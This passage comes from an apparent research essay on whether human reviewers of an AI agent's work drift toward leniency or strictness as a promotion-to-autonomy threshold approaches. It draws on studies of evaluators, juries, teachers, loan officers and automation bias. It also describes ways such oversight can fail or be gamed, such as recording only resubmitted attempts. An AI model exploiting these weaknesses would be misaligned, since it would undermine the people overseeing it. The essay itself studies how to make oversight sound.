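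The evidence on reliability is mixed. In *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions*, Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues (2024) studied ratings from several medical schools. They concluded that the ratings may be useful as feedback but were not consistently reliable enough for high-stakes decisions about a trainee's independence. *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities*, a study of Chinese paediatric trainees, reported better reliability, with coefficients of 0.871 and 0.785, where 1 is perfect. The lower figure is the relevant one for a pass mark because it counts differences in assessors' strictness as error, while the higher one only measures how well the ratings rank trainees. The ratings were also less precise around an average score of 2.7 than around 5.9, so weaker trainees' scores were less certain.

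Even perfectly reliable ratings could be lenient. If every supervisor rated every weak trainee one level too high, the ratings would be just as consistent.

### Reluctance to fail trainees

Some supervisors pass trainees they think should fail, which medical educators call *failure to fail*. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed dermatology supervisors in Australia. Six of the 48 who answered (12.5 per cent) admitted doing this in the past 12 months, and eight of 45 (18 per cent) admitted inflating a score. The true shares may be higher, since people may not want to admit this, and fewer than half of the eligible supervisors responded.

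The six supervisors who had passed a trainee who should have failed reported more discomfort with assessment, averaging 3.38 on a five-point scale compared with 2.35 for the others. Supervisors were most uncomfortable warning a trainee that, unless performance improved, they would support the trainee's removal from the programme. Six people are too few to establish much, and having passed a weak trainee may itself make a supervisor uneasy. But other research offers similar explanations for why supervisors pass weak trainees. They may lack the time to document a failure, or expect to have to write a remedial plan and defend the result to the trainee.

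In *Failure to fail*, Rudland and Rennie (2022) discuss a study in which low evaluations became less common over 15 years and junior staff gave fewer of them than senior staff. They point out that better teaching could explain part of the decline. Similarly, better code could explain part of the rise in approval rates for agents' code on GitHub.

### Verdicts when the penalty is known

Juries in nineteenth-century London convicted more often once the penalty became less severe. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. Britain abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so the researchers could compare convictions for offences that had just stopped being capital crimes with those for other offences over the same period.

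The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) reports that abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, and that the increase lasted. When the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America, the chance of conviction rose by about 5 points. This second estimate is less secure because it only compares the periods before and after, and a war changes many other things. Abolition may also have changed which cases came to court, for instance if victims became more willing to prosecute once a conviction no longer meant hanging.

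*The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons*, a working paper version of the study, criticises policymakers for assuming that the chance of conviction doesn't depend on the penalty. An operator that sets a promotion threshold makes a similar assumption if it expects the approval rate to stay the same regardless of what an approval leads to.

*Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts* (Kaplan and Krupa, 1986) reports an experiment in which 215 psychology students judged a student accused of cheating in an exam. Some believed their verdict was real and binding, while others knew it was a simulation. Some would choose the punishment themselves, and others would leave it to an authority. Participants voted to convict least often when they thought the case was real and an authority controlled a severe punishment. Severity alone had little effect. Participants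 seem to have been reluctant to trigger a serious consequence that they couldn't then limit. A reviewer whose approval triggers an automatic promotion is in the same position.

Other experiments have found no effect of severity. Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, reports that an often-cited 1978 experiment found only a marginally significant drop in convictions, and that nine later studies with over a thousand adults failed to reproduce it. In a more precise test, Teitcher had participants read about a theft, in some versions with a death during the crime, and give both a verdict and the likelihood that the defendant was guilty. Teitcher then calculated the likelihood at which people were equally ready to convict or acquit, which directly measures their standard of proof, apart from how they read the evidence.

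In the larger of two experiments, with 297 participants, the judge mentioned a short sentence, a long one or none.

| Charge | Told 2–6 years | Told 7–20 years | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 76% | 80% | 59% |
| Theft and manslaughter | 77% | 76% | 70% |

Teitcher concludes from the overlapping 95% intervals that the standard didn't change. The length of the sentence does seem to have made little difference. But two figures can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, and the gap between 80 and 59 per cent is about 2.3 standard errors, which would usually count as significant. That gap could easily be a fluke, since it is the largest of several, and the verdicts themselves didn't differ significantly between groups. Still, the comparison most like a consequence notice is between people who knew the sentence and people who didn't, and under both charges those who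 knew appeared to demand more certainty.

The historical and experimental results may differ because Teitcher's participants knew that no one would go to prison. In performance appraisal, too, the effect was much smaller in the laboratory than in the field. Hanging is also a much harsher consequence than a few more years in prison.

### Avoiding the verdict that hurts

Most of these results fit the simple rule that evaluators avoid the verdict whose bad consequences they feel most. A principal who gives a low rating faces an angry teacher this week, while a generous rating harms pupils over several years. A juror in 1800 who convicted someone of theft might have sent an innocent person to the gallows, whereas the harm from acquitting a guilty one was harder to picture. An auditor who fears harming a client, or a grader with a script just below the pass mark, may face a similar choice.

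The rule can predict harshness as well as leniency. A medical committee that grants a trainee independence too soon may be held responsible if a patient is injured, so its members have a reason to be strict.

In the expected-value model, evaluators who follow this rule weigh the gains and losses they feel instead of the real ones. If the shop bears the loss from a faulty refund and the reviewer feels only a quarter of it, the loss in the model falls from 19 to 4.75, and the highest chance of a fault the reviewer will accept rises from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. The reviewer would then approve many doubtful refunds while reading the evidence as carefully as before.

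But the rule is almost too flexible. After the fact, we can nearly always find a downside that explains why someone was soft or hard. We can only use the rule to make predictions if we can say in advance which downsides a reviewer will feel, and that is difficult when the candidate is an AI.

### When the candidate is an AI system

There is a good case that leniency should disappear when the candidate is an AI agent. A refund agent has no salary or career to protect, and it won't get upset at a poor review or avoid the reviewer afterwards. Jawahar and Williams found little or no leniency towards people whom raters knew only from a video or a written description, even though those people resembled colleagues more than software does. If managers are lenient because they have to keep working with their subordinates, reviewers don't have that reason to be lenient towards an AI agent. They would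 only have to consider the harm that a badly chosen agent could do to future customers, which is a reason to be strict.

One result weakens this argument, because it shows that assessors wrongly pass trainees even when they have no relationship with them. In a simulation that Scarff and colleagues describe, 17.7 per cent of assessors passed a trainee whose performance was clearly unsatisfactory, although they didn't know the trainee and wouldn't have to deliver the result. Some of them may have missed the faults, which would be poor discrimination rather than leniency.

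The opposing argument is that other people can pressure the reviewer as a human candidate would. A colleague may have spent months building the refund agent, a manager may have promised savings by the end of the quarter, and a vendor may be waiting for the trial to end. All three may ask why the reviewer rejected number 240. In Utah, the physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals worked for Doctronic. A reviewer in that position could be lenient without feeling anything for the AI, just as a principal may give a generous rating to avoid filling a vacancy.

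Rejecting can also take more work than approving. The principals in Shaked's study had little time for evaluations they thought achieved little, and supervisors who fail a trainee may have to write a remedial plan. If a reviewer can approve a refund with one click but has to explain every rejection, the extra work favours approval even when nobody pressures them.

Reviewers may barely consider the harm the agent could do to future users, because those users can't complain in advance. The customer waiting for $60 can complain today, but nobody knows yet which customers will lose money after the 250th approval.

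Earned autonomy also differs from the jury studies because its serious consequence, promotion, follows a favorable verdict, while a jury's punishment follows an unfavorable one. If the jurors were avoiding a serious consequence that they couldn't control, telling reviewers that approval leads to promotion should make them stricter. If the jurors were sparing the defendant, it might make reviewers more lenient, because the people a reviewer deals with are usually the customer and the colleagues who want the agent to succeed. The jury studies can't separate these explanations, because an acquittal both avoids the serious consequence and spares the defendant.

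Telling reviewers that their approvals grant autonomy probably affects them differently depending on where they work. An in-house reviewer whose team is waiting to launch the agent hears about every rejection but may never hear about the agent's later mistakes, so is more likely to become lenient. A reviewer on the complaints desk has more reason to become strict because they would have to sort out those mistakes.

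## Does seeing progress toward a threshold change judgment?

A consequence notice often comes with a measure of progress. The refund reviewer might see a counter ("240 of 250"), a nearly full progress bar, or a running rate ("98 per cent approved so far"). In the expected-value model, the display matters only because it helps the reviewer estimate how likely this approval is to decide the promotion. But people may also respond to the display itself, by letting it bias their estimates or by hurrying to reach the target.

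### A number that pulls estimates towards it

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. A 55-point difference in a meaningless number had moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36 per cent as much. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

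Later research confirms that anchoring is real but suggests that a number on a screen may not be enough to cause it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when it measured something other than what people were judging, or when people saw it only in passing. Incentives also seemed to weaken the effect, contrary to the 1974 result. *Anchoring in Economics*, which combined 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the blog Replication Index, casts even more doubt on the effect of numbers that people see in passing.

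A counter at "240 of 250" therefore probably does little through anchoring, because the reviewer doesn't have to estimate the number of approvals. A display of "98 per cent approved so far" is more likely to matter, since it suggests that about 2 per cent of refunds are faulty, and the reviewer is judging how likely a fault is. If the display pulled the reviewer's estimate 36 per cent of the way towards 2 per cent, a refund with a 6 per cent chance of being faulty would seem to have a 4.6 per cent chance. That is below the 5 per cent cut-off, so the reviewer would approve it. A refund at 10 per cent would seem to be at about 7 per cent, and the reviewer would still reject it. Only refunds between 5 and about 6.7 per cent would get a different verdict. The actual pull may be weaker than 36 per cent, because Tversky and Kahneman made people compare their answer with the number first.

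Reviewers can be right to move their judgments towards the displayed approval rate. If the earlier approvals were correct, the rate is good evidence of how often this agent errs. But it misleads reviewers who have already allowed for how rare faults are, and it misleads everyone if earlier reviewers approved refunds without reading them. In that case, each careless approval raises the rate that the next reviewer sees.

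### A goal that speeds people up

In the *goal-gradient effect*, people put more effort into reaching a goal as it gets closer. A reviewer at 240 approvals might aim for 250, and the quickest way to get there is to approve refunds without checking them.

*Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examined a large international bank that paid loan officers for lending more but penalised them for poor performance. Officers at risk of losing their bonus looked harder for new customers and monitored existing loans more. These changes were larger towards the end of the month, as bonus payments approached. The penalty gave officers a reason to monitor loans. A simple count of approvals has no such penalty, so any extra effort reviewers make near the threshold is less likely to go into checking.

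Officers working harder at the end of a month is weak evidence for a goal gradient, because the end of the month is also a deadline. An officer with three days left has few chances to earn the bonus, so even a careful calculation would favor working harder. A target of 250 approvals with no closing date doesn't create that time pressure. If reviewers still became keener to approve as they neared 250, a goal gradient would be a better explanation.

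### Exam papers just below the pass mark

For years, teachers in New York gave many failing exam papers just enough extra marks to pass. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the Regents Examinations, which students in the state must pass to graduate from high school. The pass mark was 65 out of 100, or 55 for a basic diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers marked papers from their own school.

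The researchers detected the extra marks from *bunching*, an unusual concentration of scores at a cut-off. With over 1.6 million papers, the number of students at each score should form a smooth curve, since nothing about students' knowledge changes abruptly at 65. Dee and colleagues fitted such a curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many papers should fall near them. They then counted the papers missing just below each pass mark and the surplus at or just above it. If teachers are moving papers across the line, the two numbers should be about equal, and they were. The researchers averaged them:

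manipulated papers = ½ × (missing below + surplus above)

By this measure, between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised the scores on about 44 per cent of the papers that would otherwise have fallen just short, or nearly 6 per cent of all papers in the core subjects. According to Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam*, a student was five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

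In maths and science, nearly all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. State rules required teachers to mark papers in these subjects a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but honest corrections would have lowered some scores and raised others well past 65. Scores on tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, had no such bunching.

The pattern changed quickly after newspapers reported it in February 2011. That May, the state banned schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. Some schools then joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools used central marking. The table gives the share of near-miss papers that teachers pushed over 65.

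| June exams | Marking rules | Schools that joined the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central in pilot schools only | 0.4% (not significant) | 12.3% |

Most of the manipulation therefore ended when teachers could no longer return to an answer after seeing the total, although the bad publicity may have helped. The refund reviewer is in a similar situation. A teacher re-marking an essay on a paper that stands at 63 is supposed to judge the essay but knows how the mark will change the total, just as a reviewer who sees "240 of 250" is supposed to judge the refund but knows how an approval will change the count.

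The teachers don't seem to have done it for money or for their school's reputation. In a randomised experiment, some schools were offered staff bonuses that depended partly on exam results. Teachers there pushed up 41.3 per cent of near-miss papers, compared with 44.2 per cent in the control schools. The practice was also common before the state and city began to hold schools accountable for results. Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing, though the data did not identify individual markers.

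The extra marks helped some students and harmed others. They raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Students who would otherwise have failed and retaken the exam seem to have missed an opportunity to learn the basics. An AI agent that gains autonomy through a few generous approvals might similarly miss corrections it needed.

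### Loan ratings just below the cut-off

Loan officers at a European bank got past an automated cut-off by changing customers' details and trying again. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) analysed 242,011 applications for consumer loans. Officers entered each customer's details, and the bank's software rated the application from 1 (best) to 24. The software rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off, and officers couldn't overrule it.

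One officer entered a €4,000 loan application from a customer with €23,000 of liabilities, and the rating came out one step short of passing. The officer raised the customer's monthly income by €50 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the liabilities to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put the figure back to €10,000 and issued the loan.

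In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11, which made it easier to tell what was driving the repeated attempts. Under the old rule, applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, and those that first scored 15, and so failed, averaged 3.23. Under the new rule, the jump moved to between 11 (1.93 attempts) and 12 (2.76). A rating of 12 now meant failing, which explains the extra attempts better than any change in how hard those customers were to assess.

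At the cut-off, loans that took more than two attempts defaulted more often than those that took one or two. If every officer had been correcting genuine errors, as some no doubt were, loans with the same final rating should have been about as safe however many attempts they took. Under the old rule, 12.15 per cent of the loans that took more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 per cent of the others. Under the new rule, the figures were 10.11 and 7.83 per cent. The difference wasn't significant in rating classes away from the cut-off. Loans with quicker attempts also defaulted more often, which suggests that officers were adjusting numbers instead of checking them.

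Unlike the teachers, the officers had a financial motive. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for getting a loan approved was about 20 times the extra fee for improving its rating by one step, so officers gained much more from moving a loan across the cut-off than from improving a rating elsewhere. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

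A reviewer could do something similar without approving a faulty refund. If the threshold is a rate of approvals without changes, the reviewer might ask the agent to resubmit a faulty refund and record only the second attempt. The bank's official systems likewise kept only the last attempt for each loan.

### Umpires and the call that ends the at-bat

Baseball umpires seem to do the opposite of the teachers and loan officers. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a strike if it passed through an imaginary box over home plate and a ball if it missed. A third strike puts the batter out, and a fourth ball lets the batter walk to first base. The call should depend only on the pitch's location, which cameras record.

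Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed over a million calls by 75 umpires. They focused on borderline pitches, which umpires called strikes half the time early in an at-bat. Umpires called these pitches strikes only 31 per cent of the time when the batter had two strikes and a third would end the at-bat, and 58 per cent of the time when there were three balls and a fourth would end it. For the average umpire to call strike three half the time, he had to be 64 per cent sure the pitch was a strike. The count did not change calls on obvious strikes or obvious balls.

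The two-strike bias was stronger when umpires had to call immediately because a runner might be trying to advance. Green and Daniels took this as a sign that the bias came from intuition rather than deliberation. If so, a busy reviewer might hesitate over a decisive approval without having thought about why.

An obvious interpretation is that umpires dislike making the decisive call. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?* presents the study this way, as evidence that the size of the stakes can sway a decision. In Spokane Public Radio's *Fear of Blowing Big Calls May Affect How Umpires Do Their Jobs* (2014), journalists discussing the research suggested that umpires make the safe choice because they know millions are watching and want to avoid criticism. On this view, a reviewer might withhold approval 250 because granting it would make them the person who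 released the agent.

Guy Molyneux, a pollster who also analyses sports data, disputes this in Baseball Prospectus. If umpires were avoiding decisive calls, they should become much more reluctant to call a strike once the batter has two, because a third puts him out. But the area in which they usually call strikes shrinks about as much after the first strike as after the second. The reductions are 0.46 and 0.47 square feet when we average Molyneux's figures for right-handed batters over the number of balls.

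Molyneux argues that umpires are instead using what they know about pitchers. With two strikes and no balls, pitchers mostly aim outside the box and batters swing at anything close, so only 9 per cent of the pitches left for the umpire to call are real strikes, compared with 44 per cent at the start of an at-bat. "Ball" is therefore the better guess on a close pitch. Umpires get 94 per cent of calls right in this situation, and Molyneux estimates that this would fall to about 85 per cent if they called pitches as they do at the start of an at-bat.

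Green has since given a similar explanation in Knowledge at Wharton's *Baseball Bias and Decision Making*. He says that several accounts could fit the data, including one in which umpires become more accurate by using their expectations about the pitch. Gelman (2017), in *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires*, quotes a later paper by Green and Daniels, which concludes that umpires hold accurate expectations and combine them with what they see roughly according to probability theory. Umpires' calls are therefore good evidence that a judge's standard can move with the count, but not that judges avoid decisive calls.

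The same explanation could apply to reviewers. If a reviewer initially considers every fault rate equally likely, then after n sound refunds in a row, the chance that the next one is faulty is 1/(n + 2), or about 9 per cent after 9 refunds and 0.4 per cent after 248. Before reading the case, the reviewer is right to be much less suspicious of refund 249 than of refund 10, whether or not the agent is about to gain autonomy.

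### What to expect at approval 10 and approval 249

The direction of the effect probably depends on whether reviewers want the agent promoted and whether anyone would blame them personally for the approval that triggers it. Teachers wanted their students to pass and loan officers wanted their loans to go through, and neither had much reason to fear blame for a single case. Bunching shows up only across many papers, and a separate unit of the bank took over each loan once it was made, so the officer wasn't responsible if the customer defaulted. Umpires shouldn't care who wins, but everyone can see who made the call. The evidence about blame is weaker than the evidence about what reviewers want, because the umpire findings are disputed. But it fits the experiment in which students were least willing to convict when their verdict was real and somebody else controlled a severe punishment.

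An operator can ask reviewers in advance whether they favour promotion and can decide whether to record who gave the last approval, so it can predict leniency or strictness instead of explaining it afterwards. The table lists the predicted effect of the threshold on a reviewer's standard for approving the same doubtful refund, such as one with no tracking record but a plausible story.

| Reviewer | Approval 10 | Approval 249 | Approval 250 |
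|---|---|---|---|
| Wants promotion, no personal blame | Little change | Laxer | Laxer |
| Wants promotion, personal blame | Little change | Laxer | Stricter, or leaves it to a colleague |
| Opposes promotion | Little change | Stricter | Stricter |
| No preference, personal blame | Little change | Little change | Stricter |

The formula for a decisive approval gives a different prediction. Under a simple count with no deadline, a rejection delays promotion by one case whether it comes at 10 approvals or at 249, so the threshold should have about the same small effect on judgment at both points. A clear difference would mean that closeness to the goal affects reviewers in a way the formula doesn't capture.

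To test whether seeing progress toward a threshold changes judgment, an experimenter would need a comparison group that sees the same number of past approvals but no threshold. Both groups would learn that the agent is usually right, and both would get tired, so neither factor would explain a difference between them. If reviewers who favour promoting the agent become more lenient between 10 and 249 approvals, and the increase is larger when they can see the threshold, the extra leniency is the threshold's effect. Verdicts on clearly sound and clearly faulty refunds should not change. If reviewers start to approve obviously faulty refunds near 250, they have probably stopped reading them.

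Where promotion depends on a rate, results bunched just within the limit could reveal the effect without an experiment. Legion Health's AI in Utah can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. If physicians disagreed with such a system independently in 1 per cent of cases, a trial would end with exactly four disagreements about twice as often as with exactly five. If many similar trials ended with four ten times as often as with five, reviewers were probably avoiding the fifth disagreement. One or two trials couldn't establish this, because a single system can easily finish on four by chance.

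## Does being answerable for the outcome make reviewers look harder?

Whether a reviewer hesitates over approval 250 may depend on whether they expect anyone to ask about it later. A consequence notice explains what an approval leads to, but it doesn't have to say that the reviewer will be asked for reasons. A reviewer who reads "240 of 250" could feel more responsible for what the agent does next without being accountable to anyone. Psychologists have studied accountability for decades and found that it makes people think harder only under fairly narrow conditions.

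### When having to justify a decision helps

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the experiments with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, described these conditions in an interview with Government Executive (2017). Before deciding, people have to know that they will answer for the decision. They have to respect whoever will question them but not know that person's views. They also mustn't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

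Someone who can guess the audience's views can just give the answer the audience would like, a shortcut that Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) call the acceptability heuristic in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. If the audience's views are hard to guess, the person has to prepare for objections from any direction, which means studying the evidence.

A notice that reads "your approvals move us toward automation" encourages the shortcut because it reveals what management hopes for. A reviewer who wants to please management can approve doubtful refunds and feel helpful. The plainer "after 250 approvals, this agent will issue refunds without review" reveals less, but most employees will still assume that their employer wants the agent to qualify.

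There is some evidence that professionals adjust what they stress to suit the people they answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement's text. Accountability could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) likewise warns that anticipating a third party's preferences may sometimes make a decision worse.

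The physicians in the Utah trial had two audiences with well-known views. Doctronic, their employer, wanted its system to gain autonomy, and from April the medical board wanted the trial suspended. No verdict could please both, so a physician might have had to rely on the evidence if they felt accountable to both, but not if they thought mainly of Doctronic.

Tetlock's condition about past commitments is also hard to meet near a threshold. A reviewer who sees "240 of 250" may have approved many of the first 239 refunds. If they decide that the agent isn't ready, someone may ask why they approved so much of its earlier work. Showing the notice from the first refund, rather than halfway through when reviewers already have approvals to defend, at least lets them set their standard with the consequence in mind.

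Small changes in wording may matter too. Patil and colleagues point out that a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or a curious tone into an accusatory one. They add that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. Reviewers could take a notice that their approvals grant autonomy as a sign of trust in their judgment, or as a warning that someone suspects them of approving without checking.

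### Answering for the method or for the result

Under *process accountability*, people must justify how they reached a judgment. A refund reviewer might have to show that they read the tracking record and opened the account history. Under *outcome accountability*, people answer for whether their judgment turned out to be right, however they reached it.

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured holding people accountable for how they make a decision (process accountability) over holding them accountable for its results. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability has led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and invest less in failing projects. One explanation is that answering for results adds stress without showing people how to do better.

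But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to justify their process didn't know which methods the evaluators considered good, while people who had to answer for results often knew the standard. The benefit may have come from that uncertainty. In a workplace with an official checklist, people can protect themselves by following it. For example, a refund reviewer who has to check account histories could open each one for two seconds and still be able to justify the process.

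A much longer experiment favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Over ten months the forecasters could estimate the chances of up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test, and revise their estimates as news came in. The process group was judged on how well they followed forecasting guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The outcome group received the same guidelines but was judged only on accuracy.

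Forecasters who were accountable in any of these ways did better than those who weren't. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters who were accountable for their process were better at sharing what they knew, and others who used their explanations became more accurate.

Forecasters found out whether they were right, but refund reviewers often don't. A forecaster who wrongly predicts that North Korea will test a missile by a certain date learns of the mistake when the date passes and can try another approach. A reviewer who approves a fraudulent refund may never hear of it. The outcome that a consequence notice refers to, how the agent behaves once it works alone, comes even later and depends on hundreds of verdicts, many of them by other people. A notice could therefore make reviewers feel answerable for an outcome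 without giving them the feedback that probably helped the forecasters improve.

The type of task may also matter. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment in which outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks and raised it on tasks that required people to weigh a whole pattern. Checking a parcel's tracking record against the shop's policy seems closer to a simple analytical task, while deciding whether an agent is ready to work alone seems to require weighing a whole pattern.

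### Accountability for people who rely on automation

In the experiments closest to a reviewer's job, people used an automated aid that was usually right. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes five studies of how such aids affect judgment. In the first, 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

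The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (errors of omission), whereas students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (errors of commission). The aid still improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

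Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that people look harder when they feel responsible. But the students answered the question after the flights, so some may have been explaining poor performance that had other causes.

Attempts to make people accountable have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits made no significant difference. In an analysis they ran afterwards, whether a pilot already felt accountable did matter. Pilots normally answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's questions may have added little, and the same could be true of physicians who review prescriptions. It may also be that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making the others feel accountable wouldn't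 have changed much.

Students responded more to being accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable. An agent close to promotion would presumably err much less often than that aid, so its reviewers would catch fewer errors by looking harder and have less reason to think the effort worthwhile.

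*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a smaller experiment, used a task with no fault to detect. Forty people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the AI. The extra time is consistent with greater effort, and the extra sharing suggests that accountability can also change how people treat the AI.

Accountability can reduce automation bias only where the bias exists, and studies differ on whether it does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of AI systems that help people interpret data. Some of the research found automation bias and some found little or none, even where the systems worked in similar ways.

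### A reminder on the screen

Skitka's second study tested something closer to a notice. Some students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and others didn't. The researchers also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, another learned that they must, and a third also learned about the two kinds of error people make with automation and how to avoid them.

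| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about the errors people make, and that they must verify | 2.59 |

The word "verify" on the screen had no detectable effect. Only the explanation of the errors significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions, and it didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed. A consequence notice may work better than "verify" because it gives people a reason to check instead of just telling them to. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect much from a short line that reviewers see hundreds of times, especially if it doesn't tell them what they might be missing.

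### Feeling responsible without being accountable

A notice might also make reviewers feel more responsible even if they don't expect anyone to question them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what makes people who oversee an AI system feel responsible when something goes wrong. Each of their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulty, and had up to seven seconds in each to choose an action. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out the unsafe ones until four, two or one remained. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

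People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than people with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Participants could also decline every action, but that couldn't save the drone, so it was hardly a real option. They declined in under 2 per cent of decisions.

By this standard, an approval prompt's two options, approve and reject, should be enough if rejecting changes something. A reviewer who believes the agent will get its autonomy whatever they do is more like someone with a single button. Doctronic's count of patients rises whatever the physician decides, so a notice that mentioned only the count might make its physicians feel less responsible than one that mentioned their rate of agreement.

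Faas and colleagues, following philosophers, hold that people are morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped cause it and understood enough about what they were doing. A consequence notice gives reviewers some of that understanding, but it can't do much to increase their causal contribution when each approval is one of 250. A precise counter may also make reviewers more aware of how small that contribution is.

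The participants who felt least responsible also made the most accurate choices, because the AI had left them only the right action. Among the other groups, neither responsibility nor accuracy differed much. The experiment didn't vary how responsible people felt while keeping the task the same, so it can't show whether feeling more responsible would have made them look harder. Also, the crashes were simulated, and most participants presumably had little experience with drones.

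Other people seem to let reviewers shift some of the blame to an AI, almost as much as to a human colleague. In an experiment for *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to be generous, the adviser's share averaged 37.5 if the adviser was human and 35.0 if it was an AI, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. People also didn't punish decision-makers differently for following an AI's advice rather than a human's.

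### Rejecting to be on the safe side

A reviewer who fears blame may change their approval standard instead of looking harder. Whether the standard becomes stricter or looser depends on what they expect to be blamed for. In the expected-value model, suppose that having to explain a mistake feels as bad to the reviewer as an additional loss of 19.

| Mistakes the reviewer must explain | Felt cost of rejecting a sound refund | Felt cost of approving a faulty one | Approve if the chance of a fault is below |
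|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Faulty refunds approved | 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Sound refunds rejected | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Both | 20 | 38 | 34% |

The second row describes *defensive rejection*, in which people turn down sound cases to protect themselves. In the last row, a manager who asks about every mistake makes the reviewer far too lenient, because unequal mistakes receive equal blame. This is more surprising, since asking about every mistake might seem to encourage care. Any scheme that judged reviewers on the percentage of verdicts they got right would have the same effect to some extent.

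Direct evidence of defensive rejection among people who oversee AI is hard to find. *Bias in the Loop*, a large annotation experiment, shows that effort and strictness can go together, though it varied neither accountability nor the consequences of participants' verdicts. Its 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who spent longer caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones. They may have found faults that weren't there, or rejected figures they weren't sure about.

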